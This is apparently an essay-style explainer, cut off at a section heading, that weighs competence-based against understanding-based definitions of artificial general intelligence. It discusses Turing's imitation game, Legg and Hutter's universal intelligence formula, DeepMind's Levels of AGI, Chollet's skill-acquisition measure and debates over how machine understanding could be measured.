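# Whether understanding can be a measurable criterion for artificial general intelligence

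## Two ways to define artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system at least as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, writing, planning and learning. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, handles only one kind of task. The term AGI dates from 1997 and caught on after about 2002. People still dispute its exact definition, including whether a system that performs well enough must also understand what it is doing to count as AGI.

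Suppose a system does almost every cognitive task well, including drafting contracts, proving theorems and explaining jokes. One judge calls the system AGI on the basis of that record. Another accepts the whole record but says the system is not AGI because it understands nothing. Both are right about what the system did, but they disagree about what the term "AGI" requires.

This disagreement is active now because of large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and that underlie most current general-purpose AI. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that it does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that we have "artificial systems that are generally intelligent". In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell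 points out that a model can appear to understand language without understanding it as humans do. Her reservation is milder than "understands nothing", but similar in kind.

### Competence and process

One kind of definition is based only on competence, meaning what observers can see a system do at a stated level of performance. Chen, Belkin and colleagues start from such a definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", which a commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) quotes in order to attack it. The other kind adds a condition on how the system produces its output or on its mental state. A requirement that AGI must understand is of this second kind, unless "understand" just means performing well.

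*Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, gives a small example of how the two families of definitions can lead to different conclusions. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP reads the answer from a table of past measurements. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's formula, d = ½gt², which ignores air friction. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%, because the measurements in the table include the effects of friction and the formula does not. Scientists who agree on every fact about the two programs can still disagree about which has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Those who judge by test scores will choose LOOK-UP, while those who judge by internal structure will choose EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time.

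Understanding, like intelligence, is what psychologists call a construct, an attribute that nobody observes directly and that people infer from test results. A construct can be given an operational definition, which fixes its meaning by the procedure used to test for it. If a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) defines what "understanding falling objects" means, then LOOK-UP understands them better by definition, because it scores higher. If the benchmark is only evidence of understanding, the higher score may mislead. Chen, Grimm and colleagues observe that people who report benchmark results often leave it unclear whether they are treating the benchmark as a definition or as evidence.

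Critics do not always fit into one family. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reject the claim made in *Nature* partly because they find current systems too unreliable to meet an older standard of competence, the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. They also object that good output reveals little about the process behind it, though they do not say that the models understand nothing.

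### Turing's replacement for "Can machines think?"

The disagreement is older than the term AGI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked "Can machines think?" but declined to answer by defining "machine" and "think". He reasoned that if the meaning of these words depended on common usage, the question would have to be answered by an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He instead posed a question that he considered closely related and could state in fairly unambiguous words.

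Turing's new question is based on a party game called the imitation game. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. This comes close to an operational definition of thinking, although Turing offered the game as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, not as a definition of "think". Typed messages hide the players' appearance and voice while letting the interrogator ask about almost any subject. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, an addition problem and a chess problem.

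Turing saw that the game could be unfair to machines. A machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and it would lose. A man pretending to be a machine would also lose, because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate. Turing called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well. The game therefore provides much stronger evidence when a machine passes than when it fails.

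Turing expected that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes of questions. He thought the original question, whether machines can think, was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But he admitted that he could not abandon it entirely, because opinions would differ on whether the substitution was appropriate.

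The objection most relevant to understanding came from Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon. He said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the strictest reading of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. This is solipsism, the view that one can be sure of no mind but one's own. Turing noted that people avoid endless argument over it through a "polite convention that everyone thinks".

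Turing then described the viva voce, an oral examination that teachers already used to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined such an examination for a machine that had written a sonnet with the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it would not scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day and not a special one. If a machine could keep this up, Turing thought, Jefferson would no longer dismiss it as "an easy contrivance", a phrase that better suits a recording of somebody reading a poem.

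This is a good reply to people who trust oral examinations, but it leaves a gap. An examiner knows that a student has a human brain and a human schooling, and interprets the student's answers with that in mind. A machine has to be judged by its answers alone. Turing left the mystery of consciousness unsolved, but argued that nobody had to solve it before asking how well a machine could play the imitation game.

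### Four claims behind one sentence

Someone who says that a real AGI would have to understand may be making any of four claims:

- Understanding is part of what "AGI" means, so a system without it is not AGI however well it performs.
- No system could reach the competences of AGI without understanding. This is a claim about what is possible, and a single counterexample would refute it.
- People can measure understanding, at least well enough to separate systems that have it from systems that lack it.
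- Requiring understanding would be useful to those who have to apply the definition.

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) distinguishes the metaphysical question of what it would be for an AI system to have intelligence from the epistemological question of how anyone could determine that it does. The claim about meaning differs from the claim about measurement in the same way. The claims about possibility and usefulness are distinct from both.

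Suppose a program correctly answers every physics question anyone asks it. An engineer is convinced that no program could do this without understanding physics, so she considers performance a good measure of understanding. She sees no point in adding understanding to the definition of AGI because, in her view, every system that meets the performance standard already has it, and the extra requirement would never change which systems qualify.

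The philosopher imagines a lookup table that stores an answer to every possible question and computes nothing. If anyone could build such a table, it would answer as well as the program does. He concludes that performance does not require understanding, so a definition of artificial general intelligence has to mention understanding if it is to exclude the table. However, he cannot tell from the answers alone whether he is talking to the table or the program.

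A definition of artificial general intelligence that requires understanding gives a different verdict from one based on competence alone only when a system is competent but does not understand. The central difficulty with adding the requirement is that, in these cases, performance is least useful for determining whether the system understands.

A definition's usefulness also depends on who is using it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on policy for advanced AI, recommends that policy decisions track specific dangerous capabilities instead of a vague AGI threshold. These include highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Requiring understanding would add nothing for that purpose, because a cyberattack does the same damage whether or not the attacking system understands computers. Chen, Grimm and colleagues suggest that performance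 may matter most in a tool, while people may want something more from an AI therapist or teacher.

### Four positions on understanding

The simplest response is to leave understanding out of the definition. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, the main subject of the next section, does this by ranking systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do.

Others keep understanding as a goal and test for it through behaviour. Turing's remarks on the viva make him the obvious representative of this position, although he also gave the first position its model when he replaced the question about thinking. The viva matters here because the examiner may ask something unexpected. LOOK-UP beat EQUATION on the original test, but Chen, Grimm and colleagues note that it will fail on a question about a time missing from its table, whereas EQUATION will compute the answer.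 A defender of behavioural tests can therefore agree that some benchmark scores are no evidence of understanding and respond by asking for better tests.

A third group wants to examine the process that produces the answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that very different processes can produce similar outputs. They cite an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same final classifications as the people, but on controversial sources with mixed evidence, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give confident verdicts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that the matching answers hid a difference in how people and models judged. That seems right, but the evidence is still behaviour, recorded in finer detail than a right-or-wrong score. Mechanistic interpretability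 goes further by examining the network directly to identify the internal computations that cause its outputs.

The remaining position is that AGI requires understanding and that nobody can measure it. Jefferson's standard comes close, since he required a machine to feel its thoughts and did not accept outward signals as proof. Turing doubted that Jefferson would accept the extreme form of his own argument, in which no outside test could succeed. The best-known later argument against relying on outward performance is John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who doesn't know Chinese answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book.

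### What a usable criterion needs

Whichever position one takes, it should be possible to apply a criterion for AGI to a system and get an answer. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several kinds of definition to test the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only where the definition required little more than superior performance on tasks. It failed under three stricter kinds of definition, and it could not be settled under a definition based on economic work because evidence that the systems could replace workers was lacking. One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts are open to challenge. Even so, it is clear enough that nobody can judge such a claim without first defining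 AGI.

A standard such as "better than a human" needs to specify which humans, because the median adult, the well-educated adult and the expert set different standards. For understanding, Chen, Grimm and colleagues also advise naming both the system and the thing it supposedly understands, because a model may understand English grammar but not grief, or manage a logic problem only when a person guides it through the steps. The definition also has to stay fixed, because success and failure stop being informative if its proponents can change the standard after they have seen the results.

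A criterion also needs a scale, or at least a threshold. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes how hard it is for researchers to communicate progress, and for policymakers to govern it, without an empirical basis. Researchers need a scale to track progress, but a regulator or the parties to a contract could use a single threshold if they agree on where to set it.

There also has to be evidence that distinguishes the cases. A test of understanding cannot provide it if the lookup table and the physicist both pass, or if every machine fails by stipulation. Aguilera Briones makes the general point that a definition can be passed only if it can also be failed.

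Finally, someone has to judge whether a machine meets the criterion. Aguilera Briones compares a criterion written by a company that profits from the verdict to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Both may be technically sound, but outsiders have reason to distrust them. In Turing's game, an interrogator is the judge. On the strictest reading of Jefferson's standard, only the machine itself is competent to judge, and Turing remarked that if it described its feelings to the world, no one would be justified in taking any notice.

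## Defining AGI by what a system can do

Leaving understanding out of the definition lets outsiders apply the criterion by watching what a system does. Legg and Hutter (2007) gave this option its most general form in *Universal Intelligence*. They surveyed definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and summarized them in one sentence, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they then turned into an equation. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus apply this older standard to current systems.

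### A formula for intelligence

In their set-up, an agent is anything that receives signals and responds with actions. An environment is whatever the agent deals with, such as a game or a puzzle. At each step the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will show when two coins land. The guess is the action, the state of the coins is the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the agent should always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

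The universal intelligence of an agent, written Υ(π), is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The terms have these meanings:

- π is the agent, described only by how likely it is to take each action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, described by how likely it is to send each observation and reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. The total may never exceed 1.
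- E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

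There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter chose weights that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

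The weights favour generality, as a toy example with only three environments shows. If their complexities are 2, 3 and 10 bits, their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1024. Let the third environment be chess. A chess computer that earns the full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. A crude learning program that earns half the reward in each of the two simple environments and nothing at chess scores 0.19. Real chess takes far more than 10 bits to describe, so the chess computer would score even lower. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

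The formula puts no restriction on what happens inside the agent, which could be a program or a person pressing buttons. Its main drawback is that nobody can compute K exactly, which makes it hard to build a practical test from the definition, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to basing the mathematical definition on Occam's razor. This choice matters because other weights could rank the same agents differently.

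### The reply to Searle

Legg and Hutter expected people to object that a system could score well on their measure without understanding anything. The philosopher Ned Block, for example, imagined a giant lookup table that passes the Turing test. Legg and Hutter accept that such a table challenges their measure, as it does any test of outward behaviour. They reply that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, provided that it can solve a huge range of problems.

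They answer Searle's Chinese room argument by considering two cases. If the room performs exactly as well as a system that understands, then whether it understands is "of no practical concern", and they are unsure how to define an understanding that has no measurable effects. If understanding improves performance in some well-defined situation, Υ already includes the improvement, because it covers performance in all such situations. They therefore call Υ "in part a measure of how much understanding an agent has".

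This defence of the equation is hard to fault given their stated aim of building powerful and flexible machines, and they do not deny that consciousness or emotion exists. The equation will not satisfy someone who cares about understanding for another reason, such as wanting to know whether a machine's condolences mean anything, but it was not meant to answer that question.

The reply is weaker as a defence of actual tests. Υ adds up results from infinitely many environments, so it includes any difference that understanding makes to performance in any of them. An actual test covers only finitely many environments, and two agents can tie on all of them but differ on one the testers left out. The assurance that a performance measure already counts understanding therefore holds for Υ but not for any test people could set. The words "in part" also matter, because even the full sum mixes whatever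 understanding contributes with what memory and brute computation contribute, and a high value doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Capabilities, not processes

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues (2023) applied a similar approach to real systems in *Position*, which introduced Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI". They reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew up six principles for a better one. They write that the first principle, "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes", implies that AGI systems "need not necessarily think or understand in a human-like way". The systems also don't have to be conscious or have feelings.

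Morris and colleagues give practical reasons for defining AGI by what a system can do. They agree with Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do, and they consider capabilities easier to measure and more important for judging a system's impact. They also note that scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine. These reasons concern measurement and usefulness, and they do not show that a system could reach human-level competence without understanding.

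In a footnote, Morris and colleagues allow that mechanistic interpretability may one day make processes measurable, and that such measurements may be relevant to future definitions of AGI. If researchers could reliably measure understanding inside a network, one reason for excluding it from the definition would disappear. The other reason, that a system affects society through what it does, would remain.

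This framework compares a system's performance only with that of people who have the relevant skill. For example, it compares a system's English writing with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People completing small tasks through an online service |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
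| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

To reach a general level, a system has to meet the standard on most cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they rated the models Emerging overall. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that their paper's 2025 update still did not recognise any system as Competent AGI. These ratings were judgments, not test results, and Morris and colleagues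 say that an unambiguous classification would require a standard set of tasks, which they did not supply.

### Paid work and new skills

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like that this definition doesn't depend on how a system works, and that economic value could serve as a measure. They object that some activities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value, and that a system produces economic value only when somebody puts it to work. A system that could do most jobs but was legally barred from the market would have no record of producing economic value, despite its ability. They propose counting what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it.

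Of the definitions based only on competence, economic ones have the least to do with the mind. Understanding counts only if it makes the work better or cheaper. Mustafa Suleyman, another AI executive, has proposed an even narrower test, in which a system must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues warn that targeting profit alone could encourage behaviour that people do not want.

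In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the tasks went beyond that experience. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and both learn to solve 80% of an unfamiliar type of puzzle, one after five examples and the other after five million. They are equally skilled at the puzzle, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

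The idea has precedents. Legg and Hutter quote a psychologist's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and a fast learner tends to do well on Υ because it starts collecting reward sooner. But Chollet's measure penalizes the lookup table much more heavily than Υ does, because the table's answers to every question were built in rather than learned.

This brings Chollet close to one thing people mean by understanding, the ability to cope with what is new. It also complicates judging a system by competence alone, because a tester who sees only the answers can't tell whether the system learned from five examples or five million. The tester needs to know the system's history as well. The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which grew out of this work, address the problem with tasks that should be unfamiliar to every system. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes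 the third benchmark as "the lowest common denominator across novelty, ambiguity, planning, and adaptation".

### Ten domains and one total

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) informally defined AGI as an AI system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill in each. To make this precise, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed over decades by analysing which test scores rise and fall together. They picked ten domains, weighted each at 10%, and defined AGI as a score of 100%. Gary Marcus, who disputes that AGI has arrived, is a co-author.

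Hendrycks and colleagues chose which domains to include. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and they dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. They also chose to weight the domains equally, to reward breadth. The framework specifies kinds of task that anyone can check by hand, with examples, rather than a fixed set of questions. One physics example is to find the net force on a 2 kg object that moves at a constant 3 metres per second. The answer is zero, but someone who has only memorised that force is mass times acceleration may multiply the two numbers.

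On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* takes its figures from the same table. The 57% therefore applies to one model from 2025 and should not be used as an estimate for systems released since.

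A single total can also hide how much a system's abilities vary. The table below compares GPT-5's profile with that of Even, an invented system that is mediocre at everything.

| Domain (maximum 10 points) | GPT-5 | Even |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9 | 6 |
| Reading and writing | 10 | 6 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 | 6 |
| Working memory | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 6 |
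| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 4 | 5 |
| Auditory processing | 6 | 5 |
| Speed | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **57** | **57** |

GPT-5 and Even would be easy to tell apart in use. GPT-5 is the better choice for a calculus problem, but Even would be more useful on a month-long project because it would remember some of what happened the week before.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, criticizes the ordinary average for letting a strength make up for any weakness. He instead raises each domain score to a power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, until only the weakest domain counts. Fourati's final score is the mean of the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. GPT-5 gets 24% on this measure, based on a version of its scores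 that adds up to 58. Even, whose scores hardly vary, would stay at about 57%.

The exact figures deserve some caution. A single zero makes the geometric average (p = 0) zero, and Fourati gets 16% for GPT-5 only because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. His objection also doesn't apply to a score of 100%, which requires full marks in every domain under any of the averages. The choice of average therefore affects claims about how far a system has come, such as "more than halfway to AGI", but not the judgment of whether it has reached AGI.

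A harder problem is whether tests designed for people measure the same abilities in machines. Aguilera Briones notes that a standardised procedure makes results reproducible, but doesn't establish that a test still measures what its makers say it measures (its construct validity) when researchers transfer it from people to AI systems. The same score may mean different things for a person and a machine. Legg and Hutter had already argued that intelligence testers assume a person is not just a bundle of special tricks for number sequences and verbal analogies. They pointed out that a computer could be exactly that, and get a respectable score while being next to useless at anything else. Testing ten broad domains makes this kind of success harder to engineer than a single intelligence test does, but doesn't rule it out.

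Google DeepMind's more recent framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026), does not use a single total. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which combine the basic faculties. It explicitly focuses on what a system accomplishes, not how.

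Evaluators would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then report the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty. GPT-5 and Even would get different profiles. A system above the median in all ten faculties would match at least half the sample in each one. Under the framework, even a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

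So far, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* offers only a plan. Its profiles describe hypothetical systems, and it identifies large gaps in the existing benchmarks for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. It recommends testing a system together with its tools, and concedes that a model's measured intelligence will then depend on the software around it. By the same reasoning, a person would become more intelligent when given a calculator.

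### How "understanding" comes back

None of these definitions lists understanding as a separate requirement, but the word appears in them repeatedly. Hendrycks and colleagues define reading comprehension as the ability to "understand connected discourse", general knowledge as factual understanding of the world, and visual perception partly as the ability to understand what is in an image. Their measure of reading speed applies only to text read "with full comprehension". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* defines learning as acquiring knowledge, skills "or understanding". It also quotes a definition that required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding", from the book that gave AGI its name among computer scientists. Morris and colleagues discuss tests that Marcus once proposed for AGI, which include understanding a film and understanding a novel.

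This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because in most of these places a tester could replace "understand" with a specific task. For example, understanding connected discourse would mean answering questions about a passage correctly, and the definition would lose nothing as long as everyone agreed on the questions.

Comprehension is a construct, and a reading test is only evidence of it. Suppose a model answers most of the questions correctly without seeing the passage, because general knowledge is enough. Any competent tester would discard those questions because they don't measure what the tester had in mind before writing them. If comprehension simply meant a high score on the test, the tester would have no reason to discard them.

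The rules for testing reflect the same commitment. To test whether a system has the underlying ability, Hendrycks and colleagues want to avoid tasks it could solve "through compensatory strategies". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends private questions that the system has never seen, because a system that has already seen the answers may do well without being generally intelligent. In both cases, two systems could give identical correct answers and deserve different amounts of credit because of the process they used, or at least because of what they had seen before.

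Someone who defines AGI by competence alone has a good explanation for why testers keep questions private. A score on memorised questions is a bad guide to performance on new ones, and testers need a sample of behaviour that predicts the rest of the system's behaviour. That doesn't require a theory of what goes on inside the system. On this view, understanding is shorthand for a broad disposition to get things right, including on questions nobody has asked yet. The definitions leave out any further fact about human-like thought or experience. This seems to be the best way to read Morris and colleagues as well, since they exclude understanding "in a human-like way". However, the view depends heavily on how well the sampled behaviour predicts the rest.

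### From a score to the next case

No test covers every situation, so people who use a score have to extrapolate from it. If a medical model answers 950 of 1,000 diagnostic questions correctly, and future cases come from the same mixture as the questions, a doctor can expect it to be right 95% of the time, give or take a percentage point or two.

Now suppose that 900 of the questions were about common conditions and 100 about unusual ones. Model A got 95% of each kind right. Model B got all the common ones and half of the unusual ones right, so both models scored 950. Their equal scores don't help a doctor choose between them. If she handles the common cases herself and consults a model only on unusual ones, she can expect a wrong answer one time in 20 from A and one time in two from B.

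Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, use the example of a doctor in a similar position to argue that competence alone is not enough. People they call indifferentists see no point in asking whether a model understands as long as its outputs are good. Deflationists think that language models never understand and that mathematical or statistical terms are enough to describe them. In what they call the reintroduction argument, Queloz and Beckmann reply to both that anyone who has to decide whether to trust an output will end up asking about understanding under another name.

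When a model proposes a diagnosis in a difficult case, the doctor has to decide how far to trust it. She needs to know whether the model's pattern-matching follows the way the disease produces its symptoms or only which words tend to appear together. She can't learn this from a mathematical description of the model, because the same description fits whether the diagnosis is brilliant or absurd. Nor can she learn it from the label "pattern-matching", which covers both kinds.

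So she turns to the model's record. A score of 95% on a benchmark gives her some reason to trust it, but a model could reach that score by using shortcuts, which are patterns in the questions that give away the answers. She could look only at its results on past cases that resemble this one. But which cases are relevantly similar depends on the causal structure of the disease, and she doesn't yet know which disease it is.

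What she needs, Queloz and Beckmann argue, is something about the model that persists from the old cases to the new one. She might ask any of these questions:

- Would the diagnosis change if the facts that matter to the disease changed?
- Does the model still succeed when someone varies the details that don't matter, and when the case is new?
- Does the diagnosis fit with what the model says about the disease's course and treatment?
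- Has the model compressed many cases into an underlying rule?

Each question corresponds to a philosophical account of understanding. The doctor has avoided the word but kept the concept, and they claim that any adequate alternative would also keep it.

The point about similarity is the strongest. Reporting scores separately for common and unusual conditions would expose model B, but it wouldn't help a doctor who can't tell whether her patient's condition is common or unusual, which is often true in the hardest cases.

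Queloz and Beckmann conclude that one has to look at the process that produces the output. That step is less secure, because a tester can check a model against the first three of their questions without looking inside it. She can change one blood test result and see whether the diagnosis changes, reword the case, or ask about treatment. This is the same method as the viva on the poem. Even the fourth question can be partly tested through behaviour, since a system that has found the rule should manage cases its examples never covered, as EQUATION does with falling objects. An indifferentist could accept that these questions matter and call them further tests of performance. Legg and Hutter left room for this when they said that understanding with measurable effects is already part of what they measure.

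The four questions also don't always have the same answer. A model might handle rewording perfectly and still ignore a decisive blood test. If so, the argument reintroduces several things that people call understanding, but leaves open which one a definition should refer to.

The argument is also about trust, which a definition of AGI doesn't have to settle. Someone could define AGI as broad human-level competence and then ask separate questions before acting on a particular diagnosis. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* makes a similar distinction when it says that cognitive tests are no substitute for testing a system in the setting where people will use it. This distinction saves the definition but makes it less useful to the doctor. She would learn from a verdict of AGI that the system does well over a wide range of tasks, but not whether to trust its diagnosis of her patient.

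The competence-only side's best answer is to test more widely and to report reliability along with success. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends most of this. It calls for private tasks in varied formats, with results checked by independent auditors. It also asks evaluators to state how uncertain each estimate is, whether because the tasks are poor, they miss the ability in question, or the system gives different answers when it repeats the same task. For the medical model, a useful report might give separate accuracy figures for common and rare diseases, the drop in accuracy when the symptoms appear in a different order, and how often ten attempts at one case produce the same diagnosis. It could also show whether the model's mistakes are concentrated in the answers it marks as uncertain. Unlike an overall score, that would give the doctor some guidance on the individual case.

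All of this narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because a model that was rightly unsure about 500 difficult cases may still be confidently wrong about the next one if that case differs in a way nobody thought to test. Looking inside the model also requires extrapolation. In Queloz and Beckmann's own example, a general mechanism for addition supports trust only insofar as the model goes on using it. Researchers could measure how much looking inside improves predictions compared with spending the same effort on further tests. If it predicted failures that wider testing missed, even someone who thinks only competence matters would have a practical reason to measure processes, an option Morris and colleagues raise in a footnote.

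## Choosing a meaning for "understanding"

Anyone who wants to include understanding in the definition of AGI, or to look for it inside a network, first has to say which of the word's several meanings they intend.

Philosophers separate some meanings of "understanding" by grammar. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes understanding that something is so, understanding why it is so, and "objectual" understanding, the grasp of a whole subject such as chemistry. Understanding that a meeting is at two o'clock may be no more than knowing it, but the other kinds seem to require more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can know that it is raining while knowing very little about why it is raining or what rain is.

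In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) sorts views about machine understanding by whether they require competent behaviour, the right organisation of internal states, or a connection between those states and the world. He thinks disputes over whether current systems understand come more from different assumptions about which of these matters than from disagreement about the evidence.

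To compare the candidate meanings, suppose a student and a program take the same exam in elementary probability, and each gets 18 of the 20 questions right. The program is a language model that learned only from text. In one question, a bag holds three red balls and two blue ones, and someone draws two balls without putting the first one back. The chance that both are red is 3/5 × 2/4, or 3/10. All the results for this pair are invented to show how the meanings differ, and they don't describe any current model.

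### Using knowledge whenever it applies

In 1974, J. Moore and Allen Newell published "How can MERLIN understand?", a paper about a program designed to interpret new things in terms of what was already in its memory. They proposed that a system understands a piece of knowledge if it uses that knowledge whenever it is appropriate. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, because a system may use the knowledge in only some of the appropriate situations, or may take a long time to use it.

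Herbert Simon (1977) observed in *Artificial Intelligence Systems That Understand* that AI researchers used words like "thinking" and "understanding" more freely than experimental psychologists. Behaviourism had left the psychologists suspicious of mental vocabulary. Simon tied understanding to particular tasks and bodies of knowledge, so nobody has to decide whether a system understands in general.

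To apply the definition, a tester needs situations in which the knowledge is relevant but nobody mentions it. For example, a friend might test positive for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test catches every case, but it gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, one has the disease and about 50 healthy people test positive, so the friend's chance of being ill is only about 2%. Someone who can do this calculation in an exam but tells the friend that she is almost certainly ill has failed to use the knowledge where it applied.

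Suppose testers slip ten questions like this into ordinary conversations. The student reasons correctly about probability in six of them, and the program does so in nine. By Moore and Newell's definition, the program understands probability better than the student.

The word "appropriate" makes the definition hard to apply, because somebody who already knows the subject has to decide which situations call for the knowledge. Narrow programs can also meet the definition easily. A calendar program applies the leap-year rule whenever it is relevant, so by this definition it understands the rule perfectly, even though it can't answer any questions about why leap years exist. Moore and Newell could fairly reply that the program understands the rule but not the astronomy, which is a separate piece of knowledge. But then whether a program understands something depends on how one divides knowledge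 into pieces. Using knowledge at the right time is also a competence, so requiring understanding in this sense would add little to a definition of AGI that already covers a wide range of tasks.

### McDermott's warning

In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised programmers in his field for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL, after the abilities they hoped those parts would have. He objected that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to show, and is likely to fool himself before anyone else. McDermott recommended calling the loop G0034 instead and then trying to convince people that G0034 did some part of understanding.

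One of McDermott's examples was the General Problem Solver, an earlier program by Newell, Simon and a colleague. He thought its name had caused a lot of needless excitement about a program that solved puzzles.

Whole fields can make the same mistake. Thórisson and Kremelberg note in *Do Machines Understand?* that researchers in "image understanding" and "language understanding" have paid little attention to understanding itself. Benchmark names such as "reading comprehension" deserve the same suspicion.

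Moore and Newell's definition meets McDermott's standard fairly well, because a tester can check whether G0034 uses its knowledge at the right moments, whatever the programmer called it.

### Being able to explain and infer

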